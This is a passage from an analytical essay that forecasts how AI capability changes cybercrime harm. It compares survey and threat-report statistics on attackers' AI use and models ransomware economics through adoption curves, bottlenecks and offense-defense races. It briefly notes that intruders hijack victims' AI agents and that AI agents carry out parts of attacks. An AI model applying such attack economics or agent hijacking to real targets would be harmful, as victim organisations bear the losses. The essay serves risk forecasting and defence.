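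Mandiant's distinction between AI and human failure is hard to apply when an attack involves both. An employee who gives a password to a caller reading from an AI-written script has made a human error, but the call might have failed without the script. Mandiant's figures do give some reason to doubt that AI has had a large effect on email phishing. AI is supposed to make phishing emails more convincing, yet the share of investigated intrusions that began with one fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025. However, better email filters could explain the fall, and attackers may have switched to using AI on other channels, such as messaging apps.

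Other investigators reached similar conclusions about 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes attackers as "still early in their adoption" of AI, though it reports that AI already affects reconnaissance, scripting and extortion. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that the headlines about AI did not bring "a sea change for practical defense".

More recently, in October 2026, the security company Rapid7 reported that AI was an "operational component" in 8% of the threat reporting it tracked in the third quarter (Lagonsin, 2026, *Human hackers drive attacks as AI use stays limited*). Rapid7 distinguishes this from the use of AI to discover flaws, which has grown much faster. In the documented cases, humans still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped with tactical decisions and carried out some of the work.

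The 8% is a share of reports, but *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) gives it as a share of "tracked incidents". The two shares can differ because one report can describe a single break-in or several hundred, and analysts are more likely to write about an attack if it involves something new. Rapid7 doesn't expect the figure to stay low. Its announcement, *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*, describes attackers' adoption of AI agents as "lagging the technology". Christiaan Beek, who heads Rapid7's intelligence team, called the 8% "a snapshot of adoption, not a ceiling" and argues that agents are improving faster than any organisation, criminal or otherwise, can reorganise its work around them.

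### A rise of 89%

CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. The phrase refers to groups that use AI, so the total can include attacks that those groups carried out without it. The subheading of CrowdStrike's news release shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which implies that every attack counted used AI.

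The number of attacks by AI-using groups can rise even if no group attacks more often. In an invented example, 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and CrowdStrike knows that 20 of them use AI in the first year and 38 in the second. Attacks by AI-using groups rise 90%, from 200 to 380, while total attacks stay at 1,000. CrowdStrike says that most groups that took up AI increased their attacks, so the reported rise probably doesn't come only from counting more groups as AI users. But AI may not have caused those increases, because busy groups may be more likely to try new tools.

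CrowdStrike's definition of use is also broad, covering phishing, malware development and disinformation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026). One example is LameHug, espionage malware that queries a language model while it runs. CrowdStrike found that it was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. In the formula above, LameHug would raise $A$, but its $u$ would be close to 1.

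### Where the 84% comes from

The highest figure appeared in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). It comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that manage user accounts and logins, which states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". The figure reflects what victims believed about their attackers, because the data come from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, 2026).

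Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents said they were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44% said attackers exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to the headline figure of 84%, which suggests that it combines them. If so, more than half of it concerns attacks on the victims' AI. An intruder who hijacks a company's AI assistant to reach its files may not have any AI of their own, and restricting attackers' access to AI models would do little to stop such an attack. The 40% is therefore the better figure to compare with other estimates of attackers' AI use.

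In the survey for Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI made the attack more effective. Hardly any victims could know this, because they would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI.

How often people report AI use seems to depend heavily on whether they are asked about it. The FBI applies its AI label only if a complaint mentions AI, and the label covered only 0.4% of ransomware complaints in 2025, whereas the surveys presumably asked every respondent about AI.

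| Source | What it counts | Test for AI involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Ransomware complaints | Complaint mentions AI | 0.4% |
| Rapid7's data in Lagonsin | Threat reports | AI had an operational role | 8% |
| Semperis | Ransomware victims | Victim believes the attack was AI-based | 40% |
| Proofpoint | Ransomware victims | Victim believes AI made the attack more effective | 65% |
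| Semperis | Ransomware victims | AI involved "in some way" | 84% |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks by groups that use AI | Group uses AI for something | Up 89% in a year |
| Kutscher | Mandiant's investigations | AI directly caused the breach | Not in 2025 |

Definitions account for a large part of this spread. They remove the 89% from the comparison, since it is a growth rate, and they probably bring Semperis' 84% down to 40%. The remaining gap between 8% and 40% could come from errors in what each source notices. Let $s$ be the chance that a source records AI when attackers used it, and $f$ the chance that it records AI when they didn't. The observed share is then

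$$o = sA + f(1 - A)$$

Suppose attackers use AI in 30% of attacks. Rapid7 would get 8% if reports mentioned AI in 27% of those cases and never mentioned it wrongly. Semperis would get 40% if victims recognised 95% of the AI cases and wrongly suspected AI in 16% of the rest. Rapid7 and Semperis would get the same results if the true share were 10%, reports mentioned AI in 80% of the AI cases, victims wrongly suspected it in 34% of the others, and the other rates stayed the same. Both sets of error rates are believable, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the true share is 10% or 30%.

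Sellers advertise their tools on criminal forums, but the forum data in Rapid7's report are of little help in finding out how far attackers use AI. Of 63 posts the report cites, 41 offered access to hacked networks or remote desktops. These posts suggest that many criminals can buy access, so an AI that is good at breaking in would help those buyers less than its test scores imply.

### Estimating an adoption curve and its lag

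A forecaster should estimate adoption separately for each kind of use. Preparation is the hardest to measure, because a well-written phishing email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. The estimate below covers attacks in which AI has an operational role, the category closest to Rapid7's 8%.

That figure could be too low or too high. If analysts notice and mention AI in only a fifth of the attacks that involve it, the true share is 40%. If they always notice it but are five times as likely to write up an attack with AI as one without, the true share is just under 2%. A reasonable range for the third quarter of 2026 is therefore 2% to 40%, with a middle estimate of about 10%.

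New tools often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest such curve multiplies the odds of adoption by a constant factor $g$ each year:

$$\frac{A(t)}{1 - A(t)} = g^t \times \frac{A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the share at the start and $t$ is the number of years since then. CrowdStrike's 89% suggests a $g$ of about 2. In Anthropic's study, the odds that an account rated medium risk or higher grew 2.5-fold in half a year, which would be about sixfold in a full year. Neither number measures adoption itself, so they serve only as rough limits on its growth.

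The lag here is the time from September 2025, when Anthropic detected GTG-1002, until AI has an operational role in half of all attacks.

| Share in Q3 2026 | Q3 2027 if odds double yearly | Q3 2027 if odds grow sixfold yearly | Lag to half of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 3 to 6.5 years |
| 10% | 18% | 40% | 2 to 4 years |
| 40% | 57% | 80% | 1 to 1.5 years |

The longest and shortest lags each require both an extreme starting share and an extreme growth rate. If the forecaster is 80% confident in each range and treats the two as independent, the lag has an 80% range of about 1.3 to 5 years, with a middle estimate of 2.7 years. These figures rest on judgement, and the curve assumes that nearly all attackers will eventually adopt AI. Some may never do so, particularly if bought passwords keep working.

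Recent signs suggest the shorter half of that range is more likely. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike warned in October 2026 that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within twelve months. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported on 2 December that attacks by AI agents were adding to investigators' workload. Rapid7's figure also predates most possible use of GLM-5.3. The model's weights became available only at the end of August, so attackers had about a month to start using it before the quarter ended, and analysts had even less time to notice.

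Rapid7's later reports can narrow the estimate of the growth rate if the company keeps its method the same. Assuming the true share is close to 8%, the figure for the third quarter of 2027 should be about 15% if the odds double and 34% if they grow sixfold. A figure near 8% would count against both growth rates, unless attackers had become better at hiding their use of AI.

To apply the curve to a base rate from 2025, the forecaster needs the change in AI's effect since then. Assume again that AI triples its users' successes. Under the middle estimates, adoption rises from about 3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 28% two years later, and the number of successful attacks grows by a factor of

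$$\frac{1 + 0.28 \times 2}{1 + 0.03 \times 2} \approx 1.5$$

The factor ranges from 1.06, with the lowest starting share and the slowest growth, to about 2.2, with the highest starting share and the fastest growth. The same tripling in a laboratory could therefore mean 6% more successful attacks or more than twice as many, depending only on how many attackers take up the tool.

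## Choosing how harm responds to AI capability

To replace the tripling assumed in that calculation with an estimate, a forecaster needs a response function, the assumed relation between AI capability and the amount of harm. People who argue about AI and cybercrime rely on at least six different response functions, often without writing them down. The same improvement in AI can multiply harm several times under one function and barely change it under another.

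### Cheaper attacks, more victims

The simplest response function makes harm a power of capability:

$$H = C^{\beta}$$

Here $C$ is capability and $H$ is harm, both relative to today, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly harm responds to capability. Time horizons grow 5.9-fold in a year at the faster of AISI's two estimated rates. Harm would then grow 5.9-fold if $\beta$ is 1, 2.4-fold if it is 0.5, and by 19% if it is 0.1.

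The argument for scaling is that AI makes attacks cheaper. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that attackers run short of skilled labour long before they run short of vulnerable targets. Many companies use old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly, yet escape harm because they aren't worth attackers' time. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and expect AI to expose them by making each additional attack cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) also describes skilled labour as the main constraint on the number of attacks, and says frontier AI is removing it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices.

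This argument leads to a power law if the value of targets has a heavy tail. With a Pareto distribution of exponent $\alpha$, the number of targets worth more than the cost of an attack, $c$, is proportional to $c^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.2 and AI cuts the cost tenfold, about 16 times as many targets become worth attacking. The combined value of these targets rises only about 1.6-fold, because the added targets are the least valuable ones (for $\alpha$ above 1, the combined value is proportional to $c^{1-\alpha}$). The same fall in cost could therefore produce 16 times the victims but 1.6 times the losses, so a scaling forecast means little unless it is clear which of the two is being forecast.

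Data so far suggest a small $\beta$. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025. If AI caused the whole rise, and time horizons grew 2.8-fold that year (AISI's slower rate), $\beta$ was about 0.2. Harm could still prove more responsive to capability if attackers need time to adopt new tools, but a forecast that relies on this delay should state its length, because otherwise no data could count against it.

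### Success as a product of steps

An attack that needs several steps succeeds only if all of them do:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance of passing a step, given that the attacker passed the earlier ones. In an illustrative ransomware attack, the attackers have a 20% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of taking control of the network, a 40% chance of encrypting the files before staff stop them, and a 25% chance of getting paid. They succeed 1% of the time. An AI that always got in would raise this to 5%. Perfecting a step can never multiply the total by more than $1/p_i$, which is five for a step that now succeeds 20% of the time. Even an AI that perfected all three technical steps would leave the attackers with a 25% chance of payment.

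The estimates of $p$ in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* take this form. Rodriguez and colleagues also analyze the attack chain stage by stage. They drew seven typical attack types from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the stages that required the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers, since AI could make the biggest difference there.

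In a pure product, though, doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the total, so no step is strictly a bottleneck. The least likely step just has the most room to improve. Small gains at every step also compound. Raising all four probabilities by 30% multiplies the chance of success by 2.9, whereas raising the 40% step to 100% multiplies it by 2.5.

The formula also assumes that the attacker tries each step only once. Ten independent tries at a step with a 20% success rate succeed at least once 89% of the time, so AI could produce most of the fivefold gain by letting attackers try more often, without making them more skilled. In practice, repeated tries may help less, because they often fail for the same reason, such as an installed patch, and each one may alert the defenders. A more than fivefold rise in successes per attempt when AI had improved only the first step would be evidence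 against the chain model.

### Speeding up part of the work

AI can also save time without changing the chance of success. If it speeds up a fraction $f$ of an attacker's working time by a factor $s$, output is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a ransomware crew spends 100 hours on each attack and AI does 60 hours of that work ten times as fast, the attack takes 46 hours and the crew can carry out about 2.2 times as many. If AI did that part instantly, the attack would still take 40 hours, so the crew could carry out at most 2.5 times as many.

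Making AI faster at the tasks it already automates soon adds little to the multiplier, while automating another task raises it a great deal. With the same tenfold speed-up, raising the automated share from 60% to 90% lifts the multiplier from 2.2 to 5.3. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to the first sign that AI can take over a task people still do than to higher scores on tasks it already does well.

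Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, give reasons to think that $f$ is small in ordinary cybercrime. Most criminals use ready-made tools, so writing code takes little of their effort, and success depends more on administration, customers and cashing out (turning stolen access or data into money they can spend). They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got more out of existing scripts. AI had caused real disruption mainly where criminals had already automated their work, such as in social media bots, the manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

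This is the best direct evidence on how criminals work, but Hughes and colleagues published it in March 2026, five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. They also excluded organised crime groups and states, and a criminal with a profitable AI tool has little reason to discuss it on a forum.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) answers the sceptics by arguing that attackers have often adopted unreliable tools once these lowered costs, and that even partial automation can significantly change the cost of an attack. The size of that change depends on which hours AI saves. According to *Crime is boring*, cybercrime has become an industry that hands tedious maintenance work to low-paid contractors. If the 60 automated hours cost $100 each and the other 40 cost $10 each, the attack used to cost $6,400 and now costs $1,000. A crew of fixed size can carry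 out 2.2 times as many attacks, but a group that can hire more contractors can carry out 6.4 times as many for the same money. The formula's ceiling of 2.5 therefore holds only where attackers can't hire more people for the remaining work.

### The scarcest resource

The strict bottleneck model replaces multiplication with a minimum:

$$\text{output} = \min(\text{access}, \text{operators}, \text{cash-out capacity}, \text{worthwhile victims})$$

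In a hypothetical criminal market, sellers offer access to 1,000 company networks a year, skilled operators can handle 300 intrusions, negotiators and money launderers can handle 200 payments, and 5,000 companies are worth attacking. The market produces 200 paid ransoms a year because negotiators and launderers can't handle more. If AI increases the supply of access tenfold, the total stays at 200. If the capacity to handle payments doubles to 400, the total rises only to 300, because operators can't handle more intrusions.

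The limits apply to the market more than to any one group. *Plug and Prey* describes specialised suppliers who sell capabilities and services to other criminals, so a group that lacks operators may be able to hire some, but the total number of operators still limits the market as a whole.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) makes the classic case that cash-out is the limit. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a money mule, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form nobody can reverse. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so the thief's income depends on recruiting mules. Stolen passwords also sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, which would make little sense if passwords were the scarce resource.

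A lack of outside investment also limits growth. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues study cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and ask what makes a crime start, grow and stall. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they point out that a gang can't raise venture capital and must pay for new products out of its profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". AI weakens this limit if it makes new products cheap to build.

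The loss per attack also has a ceiling. The experts who supplied estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* largely agreed that a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. For a company with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, they expected even a very capable model to raise payments only modestly. A model might find more damaging files to threaten the company with, but the ransom is still limited by what the company can afford.

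### Why so many vulnerable people go unharmed

The bottleneck case should explain why many possible attacks don't happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) starts from a survey in which about 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. If attackers exploited every weakness, a large share of those people would lose money every year, and they plainly don't.

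Their explanation is that attackers can't see in advance who is vulnerable, so they have to pay for the failures as well as the successes. An attack on $n$ people makes a profit only if

$$(1 - b)\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i G_i > K(n)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ falls for it, $G_i$ is the gain if they do, $b$ is the chance that a bank or other company stops the theft, and $K(n)$ is the cost of attacking everyone. Careless people are safe as long as there are too few of them to pay for the whole attack.

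They give the example of a $100 bank account with a dog's name as its password. If 1% of people choose such a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find, the attack works on one person in a million. The expected gain is a hundredth of a cent per person. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and share the money, so each attacker's average gain is 100 times smaller.

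In this example, an AI might find the dog's name for half of all people and the username for half, at a cost of one cent per person. The attack would then work on one person in 400, with an expected gain of 25 cents per person targeted. If the bank stops 90% of thefts, a lone attacker still makes 2.5 cents for each cent spent. But if three attackers share the proceeds, each gets less than a cent per person and loses money. AI could therefore make an unprofitable attack profitable without making it common, because the bank and competition among attackers would limit it.

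Florêncio and Herley explicitly limit their model to consumers, and to attackers who want money and don't care whom they take it from. This excludes spies, vandals and anyone with a particular victim in mind. The model explains the safety of careless individuals far better than that of careless companies, because a single successful attack on a company can be worth millions and justify hours of work.

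### Can AI remove the bottleneck?

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI may also do the work that now limits attackers. Choosing targets is probably the clearest example. Herley shows that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one success in 20 attacks, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Few such features exist. If AI makes attacks ten times cheaper, one success in 200 is enough, and the feature need only be 50 times as common. AI can also search for such a feature by reading company accounts, job advertisements and stolen files.

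Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach, such as mass phishing, from attacks that take more effort for each added target. A program that researches each victim and writes to them individually would make this distinction less clear.

Negotiation is mostly writing messages, so AI can plausibly take over much of it. AI could also help recruit money mules, since that takes persuasion, but it can't supply the people or their bank accounts. Banks can use AI to spot mules too. Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme case, the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which someone sells software that does the work of a whole criminal gang. Even then, they expect some human work to remain and rival criminals to compete harder for infected machines, hosting and customers.

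History suggests that bottlenecks can move. Herley mentions ransomware only as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. It has since become a major crime, in part because victims pay in cryptocurrency directly, so criminals don't need a mule to receive a reversible bank transfer.

In the invented market above, suppose AI multiplies access and operators by ten and cash-out capacity by three. Output rises from 200 to 600, and cash-out still limits it. If AI also took over negotiation and laundering, and cash-out capacity grew thirtyfold as a result, output would reach 3,000 and operators would be the limit again. A forecaster who uses this model should therefore estimate AI's effect on each limit separately instead of assuming that the same one will keep constraining output.

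The case for a cash-out bottleneck is strong in theft from consumers' bank accounts but weaker in ransomware. Cash-out doesn't matter for espionage or sabotage, where the attacker may want only access. Those attackers face other limits, such as the supply of exploits for self-spreading malware.

### A threshold for new attackers

Harm could also stay flat for years and then jump, once many people can do what only a few could before. A common way to write this is an S-curve in the number of active groups:

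$$N(C) = N_0 + \frac{wM}{1 + e^{-k(C - C^*)}}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of groups today, $M$ is the number of people whom AI could eventually make capable, $w$ is the number of new groups per newly capable person, $C^*$ is the AI capability at which half of those people have become capable, and $k$ sets how sudden the change is.

In an illustrative case, there are 50 groups at first, AI eventually enables 100,000 people, and one in 1,000 of them starts a group. Over five equal steps in capability, the cumulative number of new groups might be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98. A forecaster who saw the total grow from 52 to 62 and projected the same percentage growth would expect 74 groups at the next step, but there would be 100.

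RAND's two studies fit this pattern for ability, since almost nobody using a chatbot finished the harder attack chains that an AI agent later completed. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, expects the threshold to be crossed when open Chinese models match the leading American ones of March 2026. He says "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" will then have the abilities of an elite vulnerability researcher.

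Ability isn't the only requirement, and $w$ may be very small. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, although many are quite ordinary. If ordinary attacks already work, a lack of skill isn't what keeps most people out of crime, and few of them would turn to it if they had more skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "cyberattack overhangs" for devastating attacks that some actors could already carry out but choose not to.

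Murphy and Stone expect that restraint to weaken. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the code they reuse and the hours they work, and an AI-run attack would leave fewer of these clues. People who fear arrest less are more willing to attack. A larger number of attackers would also find it harder to agree to leave hospitals or pipelines alone. The threshold model would be much less convincing if open-weight models as good as GLM-5.3 were available for two years and the number of active groups barely changed.

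### Defenders who respond to losses

All the models so far hold defences constant, which is unrealistic over more than a year or two. A simple model of adaptation lets harm equal attack pressure $A$ divided by defensive effort $D$, and lets effort grow with harm:

$$H = \frac{A}{D}, \quad D = H^{\gamma} \quad \Rightarrow \quad H = A^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

All quantities are relative to today, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly defenders respond. If $\gamma$ is 1 and attack pressure quadruples, harm eventually doubles. If AI also makes each unit of defensive effort twice as effective, harm rises only about 1.4-fold. But before defenders respond, harm is four times today's level, so forecast harm can be much higher for next year than for five years ahead. The attacks also burden defenders, whose effort has risen.

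*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* is optimistic. It compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to "peak oil", the prediction that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. Oil prices did rise, and by analogy, rising losses would push companies to protect themselves well before a catastrophe.

Murphy and Stone doubt that ordinary companies will respond in time. Companies tend to raise security spending sharply after they are attacked, but much less after others are. Equifax, an American credit agency, knew that its competitor Experian had suffered a large breach. Equifax's own audit had found eight weaknesses in how it installed patches, but managers had not carried out the recommendations. In 2017 attackers entered through a flaw that had been public for two months and copied the records of about 148 million Americans. If 1% of companies suffer a serious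 attack each year and only those companies improve their security in response, at most 5% will have improved after five years.

Recent patching data are also evidence against fast adaptation. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than in 2024, even though attackers were using such flaws in more breaches. Large technology companies may well adapt quickly, and the model fits them better than it fits the small firms that make up most ransomware victims.

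### When both sides get the same tools

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this as a race to find the flaws in a piece of software. If it has $V$ flaws, attackers have the capacity to find $A$ of them and defenders $D$, and both search at random, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

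$$\min(V, A) \times \frac{V - \min(V, D)}{V}$$

If there are 100 flaws and both sides search with equal effort, attackers can expect to have 9 flaws that defenders missed when each side finds 10. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More searching by both sides helps attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but later helps defenders, because they miss few flaws.

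The model assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. In reality somebody must also install the fix. If owners install a share $q$ of the fixes and each side finds $x$ flaws, attackers can use

$$x\left(1 - \frac{qx}{V}\right)$$

of the flaws they found on a typical system. Verizon's figure for the share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed, 26%, gives a rough idea of what happens when $q$ is low.

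| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if owners install every fix | Usable if owners install 26% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 69 |
| 100 | 0 | 74 |

If $q$ is below 50%, the balance never turns in the defenders' favour, however good the search tools get. The same progress could therefore make a cloud service that updates its own software safer while putting a small manufacturer in more danger. The manufacturer's position is even worse than the table indicates, because attackers can also learn about flaws from the fixes.

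Garfinkel and Dafoe consider two complications that matter for AI. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. But defenders benefit only if the software doesn't gain new flaws faster than they find them, and companies that use AI to write more code may keep adding new ones.

The security leaders whom Otto interviewed in March 2026 think attackers have the advantage for now. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, called the next year or two "a perfect storm for offense". He, Stamos and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected two to three years of upheaval. They reasoned, as in the low-$q$ case, that AI has made flaws easy to find but repairs still take time, and that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders. Stamos added that AI couldn't yet turn most of its discoveries into exploits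 that defeat modern protections, and guessed that it would within six months to a year. Mandia now runs a company that builds AI attack agents and Stamos works for a security firm, so both have a commercial interest in such warnings. Still, they gave dates, and the few bad years they warn of are compatible with defenders winning in the long run.

### Predictions on which the models differ

A forecaster can combine these models, because they mostly describe different factors. Partial automation raises the number of attempts per group, the chain raises the chance of success, and a threshold raises the number of groups. A scarce resource caps the result, and adaptation lowers it after a delay. For ransomware in the coming year, the best starting point is probably partial automation capped by cash-out capacity. The main reason to expect something worse is that a threshold could be crossed, since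 anyone can now download GLM-5.3. Simple scaling is more plausible over five years, because AI has more time to take over the tasks that hold attackers back today.

A rise in total victims is little help in choosing between these models, since nearly all of them are consistent with it. Victims per criminal group and the number of groups are more useful, because partial automation mainly raises the first and crossing a threshold mainly raises the second. Criminals' prices may be more useful still. If AI makes access to hacked companies plentiful while ways to cash out stay scarce, the price of that access should fall and money launderers should be able to charge more.

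| Model | What should happen as AI improves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Victims increase with each fall in the cost of an attack, most of all among small firms | Victim numbers stay on their old trend for years after attacks become much cheaper |
| Chain of steps | Success per attempt rises, then levels off until AI improves another step | Success per attempt rises beyond the ceiling set by the steps AI hasn't improved |
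| Partial automation | Victims per group rise, with a jump whenever AI takes over another task | Crews of the same size reach ten times as many victims while people still do 40% of the work |
| Scarcest resource | Break-ins rise much faster than ransom payments, and access gets cheaper | Payments rise as fast as break-ins |
| Threshold | Many new groups appear soon after a capable open-weight model | The number of groups barely changes two years after such a model |
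| Adaptation | Losses jump, then fall back part of the way as companies patch faster | Losses keep pace with attack pressure for years and patching doesn't improve |

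## Combining the estimates in a scenario model

After choosing a response function, a forecaster can use a scenario model to put numbers on one type of attack at a time and carry the uncertainty through to the total. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, a group led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published nine such models and a separate paper on the method. The method has six steps: choose scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, ask experts how the factors change with those indicators, and combine the estimates in a simulation.

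### Nine attacks out of 560

The method describes an attack by who carries it out, whom they target and how. Murray and colleagues found that existing lists of attackers, targets and techniques give 560 combinations. With four cybersecurity experts, they dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

| Attack | Attackers | Target |
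|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms and regional banks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms |
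| Ransomware | Ten professionals with about $1 million | Firms with 75 to 250 employees |
| Ransomware | Ten professionals with about $1 million | Large companies |
| Causing a power cut | A leading state-level hacking unit | A utility with about 500,000 customers |
| Causing a power cut | A leading state-level hacking unit | A utility with 7 to 9 million customers |
| Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | The top unit of a leading state | A large maker of missiles and aircraft |

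The rest of this section follows the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI. The attackers are affiliates, who rent ransomware from a larger group in return for a share of the ransom. They get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copy the victim's files and then encrypt them. The victim has annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million and reasonable basic security.

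### Splitting the attack into factors

The model's four factors are actors, attempts, success and loss, and it splits success into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. It includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Murray and colleagues left out setting up a way back in, because fast attackers can finish without one. They also left out hiding from defenders, because the chance of success at every other step already depends on it. The model treats scouting and preparation as certain to succeed, because an attempt begins only when the attackers have found a vulnerable system and have the tools to attack it.

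Some steps offer more than one route. A crew can gain an administrator's powers by exploiting another flaw or by stealing passwords from memory. If the first works 50% of the time and the second 40% (invented figures), and they fail independently, the crew succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.4) = 0.7$$

Splitting a question into more parts makes each part easier to answer and ties it more closely to a test of AI ability. But the modeller must then list every route, and may forget some that an expert asked the broader question might have allowed for.

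### A baseline of $102 million

To estimate the number of crews, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates worldwide and assumed that 200 of these are crews of around ten people. They narrowed these to the 40% that target firms of this size, then to the 40% of those that both copy and encrypt files, and finally to the 29% of the remainder that get in by exploiting a flaw, which left about ten crews. Several of these percentages are shares of attacks rather than of crews, so the result is best read as the equivalent of about ten crews that carry out only this kind of attack.

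The estimated number of attempts is based mainly on working time. Half of attempts fail within a day, a quarter fail after five days of work and a quarter take ten days, an average of 4.25 person-days. Six members working full time could make about six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halved this to allow for waiting and coordination, which gives about 150 a year. Two other methods gave 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200.

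| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Indicator of AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 | 1 to 40 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | BountyBench |
| Getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% | BountyBench |
| Running code | 50% | 20% to 90% | BountyBench |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25% to 90% | BountyBench |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70% to 95% | None |
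| Moving between machines | 65% | 50% to 80% | Cybench |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75% to 95% | None |
| Controlling machines remotely | 90% | 80% to 100% | None |
| Sending data out | 85% | 70% to 90% | None |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60% to 90% | Cybench |
| Average ransom cost per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Cybench |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Cybench |

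The nine probabilities multiply to 6.4%. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. With the loss per success rounded to $0.8 million, expected annual harm is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million}$$

from 128 victims. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the ten crews' ransom income up to all the people they believe work as affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. This is reassuring about ransoms, but recovery costs make up 80% of the modelled harm and the check doesn't cover them.

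Some of the inputs are weakly supported. The figure of 350 attempts a year assumes that each of a crew's ten members has three to four successes a year. This assumption is based partly on the number of victims per affiliate of LockBit, once the largest ransomware group, but elsewhere in the model an affiliate can be a whole crew. If a whole crew has three to four successes a year, the same method gives 35 attempts a year.

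An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether the review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he disputed all three.

### From a benchmark score to a level of ability

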